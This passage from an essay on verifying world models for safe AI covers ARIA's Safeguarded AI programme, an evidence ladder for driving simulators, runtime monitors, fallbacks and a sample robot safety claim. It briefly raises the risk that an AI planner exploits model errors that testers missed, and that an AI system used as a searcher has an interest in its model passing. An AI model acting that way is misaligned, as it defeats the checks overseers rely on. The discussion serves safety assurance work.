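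In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad says the programme changed because it needs to have an effect sooner and because feedback comes much faster in information technology. ARIA has not said that models of the physical world proved too difficult, and the change is not evidence that they did. Still, the programme has moved towards the systems whose verification models are easiest to test. Ammann cites an encouraging precedent for such systems in HACMS, a US military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained red-teaming on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

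Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. For scientific models of climate or ecosystems, she suggests the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A model of a lake could be consistent with every measurement so far and still wrongly predict the effects of a catch nobody has tried.

### A ladder for driving simulators

Developers of self-driving cars have started to use learned video simulators to judge driving software. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels of evidence for deciding when such a verdict is admissible. A simulator has to satisfy each level before it can reach the next:

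- **L0:** The video looks realistic. This alone supports no claim.
- **L1:** The simulated world responds to the car's actions, and different actions lead to correspondingly different results.
- **L2:** The developers declare the conditions and the length of time for which the predictions hold, and check them there against real behaviour. The simulator detects and refuses inputs from outside those conditions.
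- **L3:** When something fails at or beyond the boundary, the developers can tell whether the simulator or the driving software was at fault.
- **L4:** Within the declared conditions, measurements show that success in the simulator predicts success in reality.

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two simulators, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They used 400 clips, each with a commanded manoeuvre such as a left curve. They then used a separate network to infer from the simulated video what the car had done.

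| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video, standard score (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Distance from real video, score more sensitive to motion faults (lower is better) | 52 | 86 |
| Commanded manoeuvre carried out (chance is 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time for which the average error stays within half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

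Vista's video was closer to real footage, but Epona followed commands better. A developer who chose by appearance would have picked the worse simulator for testing driving software. With only one pair of simulators, the comparison shows that the simulator with more realistic video can be worse at following commands, but not how often this happens. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Vista's videos came from an existing benchmark and Oefinger and colleagues generated Epona's themselves.

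Neither simulator reached L2. Oefinger and colleagues measured how long each one followed commands, but did not compare its predictions with real motion or test whether it could reject unfamiliar inputs. They did not try L3 or L4.

The ladder needs some changes before it suits a safety proof. L0 is unnecessary, since the formula v²/(2μg) doesn't produce any video. L4 is too weak, because a simulator that understated every stopping distance by 30% could still rank cars in the right order. The time limit in the table is also too weak, because it uses the average error. Some clips may have left the lane well before 1.6 seconds, so a proof would need a limit on the worst error.

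Adversarial search fits best at L2. Searchers can look for wrong predictions within the declared conditions and for inputs outside them that the simulator fails to reject. Unusual actions are a good place to start, because simulators learn mostly from recordings of human drivers, who seldom take them. One proposed detector, conformal prediction, has a statistical guarantee that depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. A planner that seeks out unusual actions will tend to produce cases that don't resemble them.

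### Checking the model during use

A developer can also keep testing the model after deployment. The ModelPlex method derives a runtime monitor from the verified model. If μ is at least 0.4, hard braking must reduce the robot's speed by at least 0.39 m/s every tenth of a second. If the speed falls only from 3.0 to 2.8 m/s in that time, the monitor raises an alarm.

That alarm comes too late on a wet floor, but the developer can arrange an earlier one. At 2.1 m/s, the robot can stop within 1.2 m even if μ is only 0.2. It could enter each area at that speed, tap its brakes, and speed up only if the floor provides enough grip. The proof would then assume that μ never falls below 0.2 and that the floor doesn't change between taps, instead of assuming that μ is at least 0.4 everywhere. Searchers can then test these new assumptions.

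After an alarm, the system needs a safe fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so they want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup has a more limited specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. Searchers should also test that model, looking especially for conditions, such as ice, that would make both systems fail at once.

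They also suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before each renewal. With ε at 0.0001, a proof over 100 steps has a 99% chance of carrying over. Over ten such periods in a row, the chance falls back to 90%, unless the checks between periods catch errors that would otherwise persist.

The monitor's log can supply some of the evidence that a clean search lacks, because it records errors in the states the system actually visits. If 30,000 steps pass without an alarm, this supports an ε of about 0.0001, provided that the steps are close to independent and the monitor would have detected any error. These data can be collected only once the system is in use, so the system should start in conditions where a mistake does little harm.

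### A claim that a developer could defend

For the warehouse robot, the relevant part of the safety case might read as follows, with invented figures:

> We claim that, from 1 March to 31 August, the robot always stops within 1.2 m on the dry floors of halls A and B, with loads of up to 100 kg and at speeds of up to 3 m/s. Two teams that took no part in building the model tried to disprove this for four weeks, using 400 braking tests, and failed. They also found 18 of 20 errors planted in copies of the model (95% interval 68% to 99%), including every error that the robot's own planner exploited when we gave it its full computing time. The claim lapses on 31 August, or as soon as anyone changes the floor, tyres, brakes or planner. If the robot ever takes more than 1.2 m to stop under these conditions, every robot that uses this model will slow to 1 m/s until we have explained why.

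Turning this claim into a probability that the model is right requires a prior. The regulator can supply her own, since the developer has an incentive to choose a flattering one. If she starts with a 30% probability that the model has a flaw, a pass lowers it to between 0.5% and 12%, depending on where detection power falls within its interval. She should also ask for the results of every search, including any that the developer left out.

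The comparison with the planner matters because planning is also a search, and an intensive search can find errors that a shorter test misses. If the searchers are weaker than the planner, the first strong search of the model will happen during deployment. The developer could then limit the planner to no more searching than the testers did, or use the deployed AI system as a searcher. Using the system would make the testing search strong enough, but it would not solve the problem of a searcher that benefits if the model passes.

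An expiry date is necessary because floors wear and planners improve. The fallback speed also needs a justification. At 1 m/s the robot stops in about 1.02 m even if μ is only 0.05, so the fallback remains safe on most ice. An equally safe fallback would be much harder to find for a power grid or a hospital.

The table shows how much of such a claim a developer could support now.

| Part of the claim | Available evidence | What is missing |
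|---|---|---|
| Declared envelope | Precise scopes for some processor models, and a measured time limit for two driving simulators | Reliable detection of conditions outside a learned model's training data |
| Search budget | Any team can record its tests, time and computing power | A way to convert effort into detection power |
| Detection power | Rates for particular simulators, compilers and board games | Rates for errors that nobody thought to plant, and for models of societies |
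| Searchers as capable as the planner | Direct comparisons in games and simulators | A method for AI systems that plan better than any available tester |
| Expiry date | The developer can set one | Data on how fast an AI system makes its own model out of date |
| Response to a mismatch | Monitors and backups for machines that can stop safely | A safe fallback for systems that can't stop |

A developer could complete most of these entries today for a processor or a small piece of software, and after some weeks of physical tests for a robot in one building. For an AI system that manages a fishery or designs medicines, she could describe the search but would have little basis for stating its detection power. Without evidence that the search would have found a flaw, a regulator should not lower her estimate of the risk when it finds none.
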